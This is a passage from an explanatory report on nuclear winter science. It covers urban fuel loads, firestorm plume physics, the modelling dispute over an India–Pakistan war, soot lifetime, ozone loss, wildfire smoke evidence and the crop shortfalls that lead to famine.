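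A survey of homes in the Indian city of Kanpur found an average of 3 grams of fuel per square centimetre of floor, which allows a rough check on these numbers. With homes like these, reaching the low end of Toon's range would require about four storeys of floor space, averaged over the whole burning area, including streets. The high end would require about 31 storeys. The true requirement is lower because the survey left out everything outside the buildings, such as vehicles and fuel depots, but the upper estimates still look doubtful. Meeting the firestorm criterion would require only about one and a third storeys, which dense districts have.

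### How hot a dry plume has to be

A plume of smoke keeps rising while it is warmer than the air around it. As it rises, it expands and cools by about 10°C per kilometre if no water condenses in it. The surrounding air gets colder with height by only about 6°C per kilometre, so the temperature difference shrinks by about 4°C per kilometre. To climb from 1 km, the top of the well-mixed air near the ground, to a tropical tropopause at 15 km, the plume has to start 14 × 4 = 56°C warmer than its surroundings.

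Real plumes need more, because turbulence draws cool air into them. The temperature excess that a dry plume needs at the start of its climb is

T* = (e^((z_t − z_0)/ℓ) − 1) (g/c_p − Γ) ℓ

where

- z_0 is the starting height (1 km) and z_t the height of the tropopause (15 km);
- g is the acceleration due to gravity and c_p the heat capacity of air, so that g/c_p is the 10 K per kilometre by which dry rising air cools;
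- Γ is the 6 K per kilometre by which the surrounding air gets colder;
- ℓ is the mixing length, the distance over which mixing alone would cut the excess to 1/e, or 37 percent.

In laboratory experiments, the mixing length is about five times the plume's radius. If the plume is as wide as the fire, a fire of 10 km radius has a mixing length of 50 km. The exponent is then 14/50, the first bracket is 0.32, and the required temperature excess is 0.32 × 4 × 50, or about 65 K, close to the published figure of 66 K. A fire of 1 km radius has a mixing length of 5 km, which raises the first bracket to 15.4 and the required excess to about 300 K. The narrower plume needs a larger excess because outside air reaches its core more easily. It climbs through almost three mixing lengths, and mixing alone would leave it with 6 percent of its initial excess.

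Firestorm plumes are far from hot enough. In simulations of fires that heat the air with 50 kilowatts per square metre, the plume's temperature excess at a height of 1 km was at most about 25 K, for a fire of roughly 1 km radius, and about 20 K for one of 10 km. These values could be wrong by about 10 K. Estimates for real firestorms are 20 kilowatts per square metre at Hiroshima and 70 at Hamburg. The excess grows with the two-thirds power of the heat, so doubling the heat to 100 kilowatts per square metre raises the excess for the 10 km fire to 32 K. This most favourable case, a very wide fire at the upper end of plausible heat, reaches about half of the 66 K required.

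A larger fire draws in stronger winds along the ground, which cool the air above the flames, but its plume mixes less with the surrounding air as it rises. At a height of 1 km, the cooling outweighs the reduced mixing once the fire's radius exceeds about 1 km, so a larger fire does not produce a hotter plume there. Higher up, only the reduced mixing matters, so smoke from a wide fire still has a better chance of reaching the stratosphere than smoke from a narrow one.

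A plume can reach a lower tropopause more easily. For a fire of 2 km radius under Hamburg's 11 km tropopause, the formula gives a requirement of 69 K, compared with 122 K for the same fire in the tropics. The simulated plumes would still reach only about half of the 69 K. The calculation therefore rules out dry ascent to the stratosphere with some confidence in the tropics and middle latitudes, but less firmly near the poles, where a plume that does not mix needs only about 40 K.

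One older result contradicts the newer simulations. In 1988 Small and Heikes simulated a dry firestorm plume that reached the stratosphere, whereas Penner and colleagues had found in 1986 that dry plumes from similar fires stopped below it. Small and Heikes used a two-dimensional model, but repeating the newer simulations in two dimensions made no significant difference to the plume height, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

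### What condensing water adds

Ordinary thunderclouds reach the tropopause even though they start with a tenth or a hundredth of a firestorm's temperature excess. As their moist air rises and cools, water vapour condenses into droplets and releases the latent heat it absorbed during evaporation. Freezing releases more heat. The air therefore cools much more slowly than 10 K per kilometre, so it can stay warmer than its surroundings and keep rising.

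At 27°C and 70 percent relative humidity, a kilogram of air holds about 16 grams of vapour. By a rough estimate, condensing all of it would warm the air by nearly 40 K. Adding the 32 K from the most favourable dry plume brings the total to about 72 K, more than the 66 K needed.

Simulations of a fire with a radius of 2 km and a heat output of 40 kilowatts per square metre tested how humidity affects the height soot reaches. In dry air the soot collected at about 5 km. At 70 percent relative humidity, with everything else unchanged, it rose to the tropopause, which was at 12 km in this case. In simulations that raised the humidity in steps of 10 percentage points, the plume behaved much like a dry one up to 20 percent. At 40 percent the soot settled in the middle of the troposphere, and above 50 percent it reached or passed the tropopause.

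These simulations treated soot as a passive marker that travels with the air, so they show how high the air rises but not how much soot stays in it. Rain from the same cloud could wash some out. Cloud droplets can also form around soot, and this might strengthen the updraft or make it easier for rain to remove the soot.

### The dispute over a war between India and Pakistan

Most of the recent argument concerns one scenario, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's cities. Robock at Rutgers University, Toon at the University of Colorado and their colleagues estimated from fuel, area and soot yield that the fires would emit 6.25 Tg of soot. They assumed that rain would remove 20 percent of it as the smoke rose, based on laboratory work and observations of wildfires. Hess describes how Mills, Toon and Robock put the remaining 5 Tg into a climate model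 in 2014, at heights between 9 and 13.5 km. They chose these heights to match simulations of the Hamburg fire and of a 2001 wildfire at Chisholm in Canada. The team assumed the firestorms and their plumes rather than simulating them in the model.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fireball, the fire and the rise of the smoke in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), and found no nuclear winter. They used a suburb of Atlanta as a stand-in for an Indian or Pakistani city because they had data on its buildings and vegetation. The air in their model was dry and stable. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 km. Most of it remained below 9 km, where rain removed 78 percent within two months.

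In the version of the Los Alamos simulation with rubble, about 6 percent of the soot had reached the stratosphere when the simulation ended at 40 minutes. The 80 percent in the Rutgers work is the share of soot that survives the first rain, most of it still in the troposphere. Over the next two weeks, sunlight warms this soot and lifts it further. In the 2014 model, 60 to 70 percent of the surviving 5 Tg reached the stratosphere this way, which is about half of all the soot emitted. Allowing for later ascent in the Los Alamos case as well raises its 6 percent to about 21 percent, by one estimate. The gap between the comparable figures is then closer to a factor of two or three than to thirteen.

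The two soot totals, 6.25 and 3.7 Tg, greatly understate the disagreement about emissions. Reisner's suburb had less than a tenth of the fuel that Toon estimated for South Asian cities, but his team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. They later said that this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. With a realistic soot yield, their fires would have emitted between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg instead of 3.7 Tg.

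Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had not simulated a firestorm. They calculated fuel loads of 0.14 and 0.91 grams per square centimetre for the Atlanta suburb, depending on the area averaged, which were below the firestorm criterion of 4. They also criticised the simulation's wind, its dry and stable air, and its 40-minute duration, since the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for many hours. In 2017, condensing water had helped smoke from wildfires in British Columbia reach the stratosphere, but the Los Alamos model left out condensation.

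In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues agreed that their simulated fire was not a firestorm, although its wind of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for one, and that the effect of latent heat needed more research. They defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other light fuels burn first and supply most of the soot that can reach great heights. They also ran two new simulations with more fuel than the original. Raising the fuel eighteenfold between them, from 4 to 72 grams per square centimetre, less than tripled the soot, from about 8.5 Tg to about 24 Tg. They attributed this to the fire using up oxygen faster than the wind can replace it.

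The case with 72 grams had updrafts of nearly 180 metres per second and met the description of a firestorm, but only 6.4 percent of its soot had reached the stratosphere after 40 minutes, about the same share as in the suburb. This is weaker evidence against the Rutgers position than it first appears, because both new simulations again used dry air, and the plume calculation predicts that a dry plume falls short however much fuel is below it. The simulations show that more fuel cannot replace water, but they do not establish how a firestorm would behave in humid air.

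A third team, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, included moisture. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated the same 100 explosions with different amounts of burned fuel. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. When they switched off latent heat, the soot collected at 8 km instead of about 15 km.

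This result supports the Rutgers view of how smoke rises, but it is not independent evidence of how much smoke the fires would produce. To allow comparison with the earlier studies, the Livermore team released the same 5 Tg of smoke for every 100 fires. They also set the heat of the fires in advance and assumed flat ground and evenly spread fuel. They described it as a worst case that all 100 bombs would cause fires like Hiroshima's rather than Nagasaki's.

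The WRF-Fire simulations, published in 2021, varied the weather over fires of 2 and 4 km radius, representing the areas that 15 and 100 kiloton bombs would ignite. None of the fires became a firestorm, even with 1.3 grams of logging debris per square centimetre, the most the model allows. Humidity still greatly affected how high the smoke rose. For the smaller fire, the share of smoke above 12 km rose from 0.5 percent in dry air to 13.6 percent at 75 percent relative humidity. The simulations ended at 90 minutes and left out the warming of smoke by sunlight.

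| Simulations | Fuel burned or available (g/cm²) | Air | Firestorm | Soot lofted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, Toon and Robock, 2014 | 12.6 to 94.5 in the leading targets | 20% of soot removed by rain | Assumed | 80% placed at 9 to 13.5 km |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | 0.14 or 0.91 | Dry | No | About 6% in the stratosphere after 40 minutes |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2019 | 4 and 72 | Dry | Yes at 72 | 5.5% and 6.4% after 40 minutes |
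| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | 1 and 16 | Moist | Assumed | None at 1; reaches the stratosphere at 16 |
| WRF-Fire, 2 km radius | 1.3 | Dry to 75% humidity | No | 0.5% to 13.6% above 12 km after 90 minutes |

### Disagreements about cities and about physics

The two main camps agree about how soot affects the climate once it is in the upper troposphere. They used the same climate model, and when the Los Alamos team simulated 5 Tg of soot at that height, they got climate effects similar to those in the earlier studies. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about what happens between the explosion and the soot's arrival there.

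Many of these differences concern inputs, and surveys and weather records could reduce the uncertainty in them. The most important input is the amount of fuel per unit area in South Asian cities. Wagman and colleagues found no climate effect at 1 gram per square centimetre and a clear one at 16, so the threshold in their model lies between those values. American residential areas are close to the lower one. Humidity also matters. Global average relative humidity near the ground is about 75 percent, so a completely dry atmosphere is a poor default. But much of Pakistan and northern India is far drier before the monsoon than during it, so the season of the war could matter as much as the number of bombs.

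The evidence has largely resolved the physical dispute about latent heat. Three separate teams, using two atmospheric models, found higher plumes when the air was moist, and the temperature formula explains why. Reisner's team argued that wildfire storm clouds are exceptional and a poor guide to city fires. That is a fair caution against assuming that city plumes would rise as high as wildfire plumes, but it does not justify leaving water out of the models.

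The effect of rain is still uncertain. When water vapor condenses in the plume, it releases heat that lifts the smoke, but it also forms rain that removes soot. A simulation that includes the heat but not the removal will therefore tend to overestimate how much soot survives. In the WRF-Fire simulations of a fire with a 2 km radius, 11.6 percent of the smoke ended up above 9 km in air at 25 percent humidity, compared with 14.5 percent in dry air, because falling rain dragged smoky air down. At higher humidity the extra lift outweighed this loss, and for a fire with a 4 km radius it did so even at 25 percent. Reisner's team suggests that rain could remove more than the 20 percent of soot that the Rutgers group assumes. No simulation has yet combined a full city firestorm, moist air and a detailed treatment of soot in clouds.

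Rubble may also affect how a city burns. Reisner and colleagues argue that the blast would flatten concrete buildings and bury their contents, which would smoulder for lack of air. In their view, the centre of the target would burn poorly, leaving a ring of fire that cannot form a single column. If they are right, high fuel loads would matter less, since fuel under broken concrete contributes little heat. Reisner's later simulations produced no firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. Robock's group points to the firestorm at Hiroshima, but most of that city's buildings were wooden.

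Oxygen supply may also limit the fire. In the WRF-Fire simulations, winds of up to 15 metres per second brought in enough fresh air to keep the flames going. But those fires had at most a fiftieth of the fuel in the largest Los Alamos case, so the simulations did not test the saturation that Reisner found at 72 grams.

Researchers at Los Alamos do not rule out a severe outcome. Reisner estimated in 2019 that it would take attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in one region to affect the climate significantly. Hess cites a forecast that India and Pakistan could have 400 to 500 warheads by 2025, and Toon and colleagues calculated that a war with 250 of them could put 16 to 36 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere. Using more bombs would produce more smoke but would not by itself make any one plume rise higher.

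### What the National Academies found uncertain

The National Academies trace the uncertainty to the choice of targets. Their committee proposes four baseline scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and notes that the real number could be much higher or lower in each. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, but the committee thinks it would more likely use about half. The committee also wants scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, which could change the soot total substantially because there is far less to burn around a missile silo in farmland than in a city centre.

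The committee found that researchers know less about fuel in cities than in forests, and that old urban fires may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed. A blast wave can blow out flames started by the flash of heat, but it can also break open buildings and start new fires. Nobody knows how much firefighters could do after an attack that had damaged roads and water pipes. Estimates vary widely for both the soot yield e and the ratio of black soot to lighter organic particles, which affects how strongly sunlight warms the smoke.

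The committee calls the removal of particles by rain a major unknown. Removal depends on the size and shape of the soot, its height in the cloud, and whether organic compounds coat it and make it attract water. Most current plume models cannot represent moisture, cloud droplets and soot removal together. The committee recommends that researchers vary the height, amount and composition of the smoke across the plausible range instead of assuming a single height, and that the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons coordinate work on better maps of urban fuel.

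Researchers still have much to learn about how fire plumes behave. *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) follows 100,000 parcels of air through a storm cloud above a wildfire. Moisture in the burning plants can feed the cloud, but boiling it off takes a large share of the fire's heat. Rain-cooled air can also sink and flow back into the flames, a feedback that a model with a fixed heat source cannot reproduce. Urban fuel is usually drier than living vegetation, so a city fire would lose less heat to evaporation, but its cloud would have to draw more of its water from the surrounding air.

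Other researchers have simulated two large Californian fires, the Bear Fire of 2020 and the Caldor Fire of 2021, with one, four and eight times the standard estimate of surface fuel, to find out how much must burn to match the winds and plume heights that radar recorded. Models that combine fire and weather often fail to reproduce the extreme updrafts in such fires. Researchers can use radar to detect this error in simulations of wildfires, but the last city firestorm burned in 1945, and no comparable measurements of its plume exist.

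## How long the smoke stays and how much it cools the Earth

Once soot reaches the upper troposphere, its effect on the climate depends on whether sunlight lifts it before rain washes it out. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it, a process called self-lofting. Volcanic sulphate mostly reflects sunlight, so it rises very little after an eruption.

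How long smoke stays in the stratosphere depends largely on how high it rises. In the lowest part of the stratosphere outside the tropics, air can drift sideways into the tropical troposphere, where rain removes the smoke. Above about 15 km, in a region meteorologists call the overworld, air cannot drift out this way, and soot leaves mainly by sinking in a circulation that takes about three years to turn over. According to *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019), smoke from forest fires usually enters below this level and soon disappears, whereas self-lofting would carry the soot from a nuclear war above it.

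One simulation used 150 Tg of soot, an amount based on a war with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. The soot covered most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and was drifting into the Southern Hemisphere after two. Some of it eventually reached 80 km. It heated parts of the stratosphere by more than 100°C for about three years. By cooling the surface, the soot also weakened convection, and upward motion fell by more than 80 percent for up to four years. This slowed the circulation that carries soot out of the stratosphere, so the soot stayed there longer.

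Modellers describe the soot's lifetime with an e-folding time τ, after which 37 percent of the mass remains:

M(t) = M₀ e^(−t/τ)

For the standard case of 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan, published values of τ range from two or three years in the Livermore model to 8.7 years in the simulation reported in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and Robock, 2014). After five years, 14 percent of the soot is still in the air if τ is 2.5 years, and 56 percent if it is 8.7 years.

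The models differ partly in how high the soot rises and partly in whether its particles can grow. Mills and his colleagues kept the particle size fixed. In the simulation by Coupe and colleagues, particles collided and stuck together, and their average radius grew from about 0.1 to more than 1 micrometre in two years. Larger particles fall faster. The 150 Tg of soot had an e-folding time of 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in an older model with fixed-size particles. After ten years less than 2 Tg remained, compared with 19 Tg in the older model. A constant e-folding time of 3.5 years would have left almost 9 Tg, but the soot fell out faster once the particles had grown.

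### Lofting that grows faster than the injection

A denser cloud of soot absorbs more heat in the same volume of air, so it should rise faster and lose a smaller share to rain. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in the Canadian Earth System Model by releasing 12, 16, 20 or 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia in the first week of January. The mass of soot in the overworld peaked at 2.0 Tg in June with the 12 Tg release and at 5.2 Tg with the 24 Tg release. Doubling the release therefore multiplied the peak by 2.6 and raised it from 17 to 22 percent of the soot released.

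The soot from the larger injection also lasted a few months longer. Between six and fifteen years after the war, the world was on average 0.17°C colder with 12 Tg of soot and 0.62°C colder with 24 Tg, so twice the soot caused 3.6 times the cooling. This is a positive feedback, but the results don't show a threshold, because the share rises gradually and can't exceed 100 percent.

Other models already loft most of the soot from small injections, which leaves much less room for the effect. The National Academies found that, across five studies of a 5 Tg injection, an average of 3.5 Tg was still in the stratosphere in the second year, more than the Canadian model lofted from 12 Tg. If those models are right about small injections, the share of soot lofted can rise only a little further in larger ones.

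The smallest injection, 12 Tg, also produced a brief warming after the initial cooling. In the first two months, the global average temperature fell by 0.39°C with 12 Tg and by 0.60°C with 24 Tg. From June to August, it was 0.36°C above normal with 12 Tg but still 0.1°C below normal with 24 Tg. With 20 Tg, the amount the team simulated most often, parts of Tibet were 3 to 5°C warmer than normal that summer. Rainfall stayed below normal throughout.

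Cheung and colleagues attribute the warming partly to soot that stayed in the lower atmosphere, absorbed sunlight and warmed the air, which sent more infrared radiation down to the ground. This added about 6 watts per square metre (W/m²) at the surface with either 12 or 24 Tg. But the surface lost 13 W/m² of sunlight with 12 Tg and 27 W/m² with 24 Tg, so the extra infrared can't explain the warming by itself. The surface would also have to lose less heat through evaporation and rising air, which is plausible because warm air overhead suppresses convection.

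Both referees who reviewed *Unexpected land-surface warming* asked for a better explanation of the warming. Robock, whose own group has found longer soot lifetimes, suggested that heating might have evaporated clouds or that a weaker monsoon might have produced fewer of them. He also asked why the soot disappeared so quickly. The other referee suspected a change in the winds and pointed out that the team had run the 12, 16 and 24 Tg cases only three times each, which the referee considered enough to estimate the mass of soot but not to establish how temperature depends on it. The evidence for disproportionate lofting is therefore stronger than the evidence for summer warming.

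The model has other weaknesses for this purpose. It represents the stratosphere coarsely, does not simulate soot particles sticking together, and treats all soot as water-attracting from the start, which helps rain remove it. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies with 5 or 150 Tg. The model became unstable above about 40 Tg, so it can't show where the disproportionate growth ends.

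### Saturation at high loads

Dimming weakens per tonne as soot accumulates, for the same reason that a second pane of dark glass stops less light than the first. The National Academies compared the simulations in the second year after a war, when soot had spread over both hemispheres. For injections of up to about 5 Tg, each teragram in the stratosphere cut sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 W/m². With larger loads the effect flattened. Their fitted curve for the change in sunlight, in W/m², simplifies to

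ΔS = 124 e^(−0.028m) − 123

where m is the mass of soot in the stratosphere in teragrams. It gives a loss of about 61 W/m² for 25 Tg, 92 for 50 Tg and 115 for 100 Tg, out of a normal global average of around 160. The first doubling increases the loss by half and the second by only a quarter.

Cooling also saturates as the amount of smoke increases. Simulations of 150 Tg give about 9°C of cooling, whereas the rate for small injections, 0.27°C per teragram, would give about 40°C. Disproportionate lofting may therefore matter most for wars that put a few teragrams into the stratosphere, while saturation dominates in the largest ones.

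Volcanic sulphate has a further kind of saturation, because more crowded particles collide more often. If N is the number of particles in a given volume and K measures how readily they merge, then dN/dt = −KN², and

N(t) = N₀ / (1 + K N₀ t)

When the starting number N₀ is large, N soon approaches 1/(Kt), whatever N₀ was. Ten times as much sulphate therefore forms about the same number of particles, each ten times as heavy and about 2.2 times as wide. Because a particle's mass grows with the cube of its radius but its cross-sectional area grows only with the square, the total cross-sectional area increases only about 4.6 times. The larger particles also fall out sooner.

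Timmreck, Lorenz and colleagues (2009), in *Limited temperature response to the very large AD 1258 volcanic eruption*, report that the 1258 eruption put about ten times as much sulphate into the stratosphere as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991, yet the Earth cooled little more than the roughly 0.4°C that followed Pinatubo. Timmreck, Graf and colleagues (2010), in *Aerosol size confines climate response to volcanic super-eruptions*, applied the same reasoning to the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, which was up to 100 times as large as Pinatubo. In *Surprising particle growth after large volcanic eruptions*, Jason English contrasts their estimate of 3.5°C of cooling with an earlier one of 10°C. McGraw (2024) points out that natural climate records cannot settle how much super-eruptions cooled the Earth, so estimates depend on models.

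This limit applies only partly to soot. In the model that Coupe and colleagues used, soot particles form loose chains, and a gram of soot absorbs almost as much light after the chains grow as before. Clumping therefore makes soot fall out sooner without making it much less effective while it remains. In the first few years, their model cooled the Earth slightly more than the older model did, even though its soot fell out sooner. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clumping, because they also assumed that each gram absorbs more than twice as much light as in the older model.

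In the simulations, a teragram of soot also cools the Earth about 25 times as much as a teragram of sulphate particles from Pinatubo did. Pinatubo's cloud contained about 35 Tg of these particles, so each teragram cooled the Earth by about 0.01°C.

### Small and large wars compared

The table compares the two standard cases. The rainfall figure for 5 Tg is an approximation based on the relation between dimming and rainfall across the simulations.

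| Global effect | 5 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cooling | 1.4°C | about 9°C |
| Largest loss of rain and snow | about 5% | 47% to 58% |
| Loss of sunlight at the surface | about 10 W/m² in year 2 | up to 100 W/m² in year 1 |
| E-folding time of the soot | 2 to 8.7 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |

Thirty times as much soot causes six or seven times as much cooling. The soot from the smaller war stays in the air longest, but mostly because Mills and his colleagues modeled it as particles that could not grow.

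Land cools more than the global average. In the 2014 simulation with 5 Tg, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by 1.5 to 5°C in summer and 2 to 8°C in winter. With 150 Tg, the interiors of North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. In Iowa, the daily minimum temperature rose above freezing only once in two years. The Asian summer monsoon did not return for at least seven years.

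Soil responds to a loss of sunlight within a month because it stores only about as much heat as a metre of seawater. The ocean's well-mixed top layer, about 70 metres deep, takes roughly a decade. The greatest cooling therefore comes two to four years after the war, although the sky is darkest in the first year. Snow and sea ice also spread and reflect more sunlight. In the 150 Tg simulation, the dimming had ended by year ten, but the Earth was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than normal up to 15 years after the war. The National Academies cite work from 2022 suggesting that a large enough injection of soot could expand the ice for a century. That expansion would count as a tipping point if it persisted after the soot had gone.

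A war farther north than one between India and Pakistan would distribute the cooling differently. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) simulated 5 Tg of soot from a war at the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by an average of about 1°C, Russia by 5°C and the United States by 4°C. Precipitation dropped by about 40 percent over mid-latitude croplands, and the tropical rain belt moved 2 to 6 degrees south. The disruption lasted about six years. They calculated that about 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material carried with the soot would come down in the Southern Hemisphere, which shows how far the soot would spread.

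These results depend on the team's assumption of 5 Tg of smoke, which they placed directly in the stratosphere. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates that 100 bombs of 15 kilotons could release 1.4 to 7.1 Tg if 30 to 70 percent of the region's urban fuel lay within the burned areas. For the fallout estimate, however, the team spaced the bombs evenly over 613,000 square kilometres, so fires the size of Hiroshima's would cover only about 0.2 percent of the area. The climate results therefore describe attacks concentrated on cities rather than a war fought along a front line.

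### Damage to the ozone layer

Hot soot also damages the stratospheric ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Warming the tropopause, the lower boundary of the stratosphere, also lets in more water vapour, which sunlight splits into fragments that destroy ozone. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs add to the loss.

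Bardeen and colleagues (2021) calculated that 5 Tg of soot would destroy about 25 percent of the world's ozone, which would take about 12 years to recover. Yook and colleagues (2025) added reactions on organic particles and chlorine and bromine from burning cities, and found a loss of about 40 percent. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found a loss of only about 12 percent for the same mass of soot from a war between India and Pakistan.

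Their main finding is that a simulated war between the United States and Russia that released 16 Tg of soot destroyed about as much ozone as the 5 Tg war nearer the equator. They call the tropical loss "greater" in their title but "comparable" in their results. Even if the losses were only comparable, each tonne of soot did about three times as much damage in the tropics. One likely reason is that tropical air rises into the stratosphere and sunlight there is strong all year, so soot climbs higher and stays longer. But the three estimates for 5 Tg also differ by more than a factor of three. The comparison between the two wars is more useful than either absolute figure because both come from the same model.

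Soot can delay the increase in ultraviolet radiation that ozone loss causes. In Bardeen and colleagues' simulation of a 150 Tg war, soot at first blocked more ultraviolet than the damaged ozone layer let through. As the soot thinned, ozone losses reached about 75 percent. Six to ten years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics exceeded 35; anything above 11 counts as extreme. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used these simulations to estimate that a 5 Tg war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years, while a 150 Tg war would result in about 8,500 fewer over 15 years. These figures exclude deaths from the war itself and from famine, and assume that people go outdoors as much as before.

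### Tests on real smoke

In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan, who had helped write the 1983 study of nuclear winter, warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the climate of southern Asia, but it did not. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who studied the smoke from aircraft, reported in 1992 that the fires emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or about 0.1 Tg a month. In parts of the Gulf the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight, but it was less black than expected, stayed low and did not last long. The fires confirmed that soot can darken a region and showed that self-lofting does not lift every dark plume out of the lower atmosphere. They provided no evidence about what happens to soot that starts near the tropopause.

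In August 2017, storm clouds above forest fires in western Canada lifted a few tenths of a teragram (Tg) of smoke to about 12 km. Sunlight warmed the smoky air by about 7°C, and Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that the smoke rose to about 22 km within two months. This was the first clear demonstration of smoke self-lofting into the stratosphere, which researchers had predicted decades earlier. Satellites tracked the smoke for eight months, but it lasted about 40 percent less time than the researchers studying it had calculated, because reactive oxygen molecules broke it down. Only a few percent of the smoke was soot, perhaps 0.01 Tg, and the smoke's effect on the climate was too small to measure.

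The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere. Isolated bubbles rose as high as 35 km, but most of the smoke stayed below about 22 km and warmed the air by less than 4°C. In 2021, Yu and colleagues inferred from this behaviour that the smoke was about 2.5 percent soot and the rest mostly organic matter. City fires burn with less oxygen and probably produce a higher proportion of soot, so their smoke could rise further and last longer. Observations of the Australian smoke support the basic physics, but they can't determine the proportion of soot in smoke from a burning city.

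The fires also involved chemistry that models of nuclear war had left out. Reactions on organic smoke particles destroyed an estimated 3 to 5 percent of the ozone over the southern middle latitudes. Based on simple scaling, the National Academies consider a loss of 10 to 25 percent in the middle latitudes plausible after a 5 Tg injection, with larger losses if the smoke contains more soot. Organic matter can also block more sunlight. Adding 15 Tg of it to 5 Tg of soot reduced sunlight at the surface in the first year by about another 20 percent in one model and about another 75 percent in the Livermore model. But organic matter may also make particles clump and fall out sooner, so models that omit it could either underestimate or overestimate the cooling.

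Li, Dykema and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced radiative cooling by large aerosol particles from wildfire-driven thunderstorms*, have since used aircraft to sample smoke that had left a fire only five days earlier. Its particles were mostly 500 to 600 nanometres across, more than twice the starting width in the 150 Tg simulation. They had grown inside the thunderstorm cloud and then by colliding with each other. They increased the radiation leaving the Earth by 30 to 36 percent compared with the smaller particles in ordinary wildfire smoke. These measurements count against models that fix soot particles at a small size, but they do not show how quickly nearly pure soot would clump or how long it would then stay up.

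The Australian smoke was 2.5 percent soot, or about 0.025 Tg, which is one two-hundredth of the 5 Tg case. If each teragram cools the Earth by 0.27°C, that soot alone would cool it by less than a hundredth of a degree, far too little to detect. The smoke was also too thin to test whether lofting speeds up in denser clouds or whether dimming saturates. The only known soot cloud larger than those in the nuclear simulations followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, when fires may have released tens of thousands of teragrams, and no event of intermediate size has been observed.

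## How failed harvests and broken supply lines become famine

A grain crop has to collect a certain amount of warmth before it ripens. Agronomists measure this warmth in degree days. For each day of the season, they count how far the average temperature T is above a base T_b, below which the plant barely grows, and add up the results:

G = Σ max(0, T − T_b)

Suppose a variety of maize has a base temperature of 10°C and needs 1,400 degree days to ripen. In a frost-free season of 150 days that averages 20°C, it accumulates 1,500 and ripens with ten days to spare. If every day is 1°C colder, it accumulates only 1,350, and the autumn frost arrives before the grain is ripe. With these invented numbers, the threshold is a cooling of about 0.7°C. The real threshold would be lower, because cooling also shortens the frost-free season.

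The same cooling does more damage where summers are already cool. A drop of 2°C removes 12 percent of the degree days in a season that averages 27°C, but 40 percent in one that averages 15°C. One simulated war between India and Pakistan puts 27 Tg of soot into the stratosphere and reduces harvests by more than half across much of the northern middle and high latitudes, but by less than a tenth in India and Pakistan themselves.

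Fields in different climates reach their limits at different amounts of cooling, so the world harvest declines gradually. In the same simulations, the four main crops lose 7 percent of their calories over the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, up to 50 percent with 47 Tg and about 90 percent with 150 Tg. Even a 7 percent loss would be larger than any since global records began in 1961.

The National Academies cite a comparison of several crop models in which 5 Tg of soot reduces the harvests of major crops by 3 to 16 percent. They warn that the speed of the resulting cooling may do more harm than its size. Researchers have mostly studied slow warming, and the Academies consider existing farm models poorly suited to a sudden shock.

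### Stocks, export bans and farm supplies

Stored food delays a famine and can make it start abruptly. Suppose the world's stores hold 30 percent of a year's consumption. If harvests fall by 7 percent, the stores cover the gap for about four years. If harvests fall by half, the stores run out after seven months, and people who had eaten normally until then lose half their food. Rationing from the start would make the worst year less severe, with consumption cut by 35 percent in each of the first two years instead of 20 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second.

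Trade can also stop suddenly. A government that fears a shortage may ban exports, which raises prices abroad and gives other exporters a reason to do the same. Simulated harvests fall especially sharply in Russia and the United States, both major exporters. The National Academies report that several years of losses in the main producing regions would limit food supplies despite reserves, with the worst effects in poor countries where hunger is already widespread.

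Farms also depend on fuel, fertiliser, seed and labour, and the timing matters as much as the amount. Diesel that arrives a month after planting does little for that year's harvest. The Academies expect a war to destroy factories and transport routes and drive farm workers from their land, which would reduce harvests even where the weather was good enough to grow crops.

### An estimate of deaths after two years

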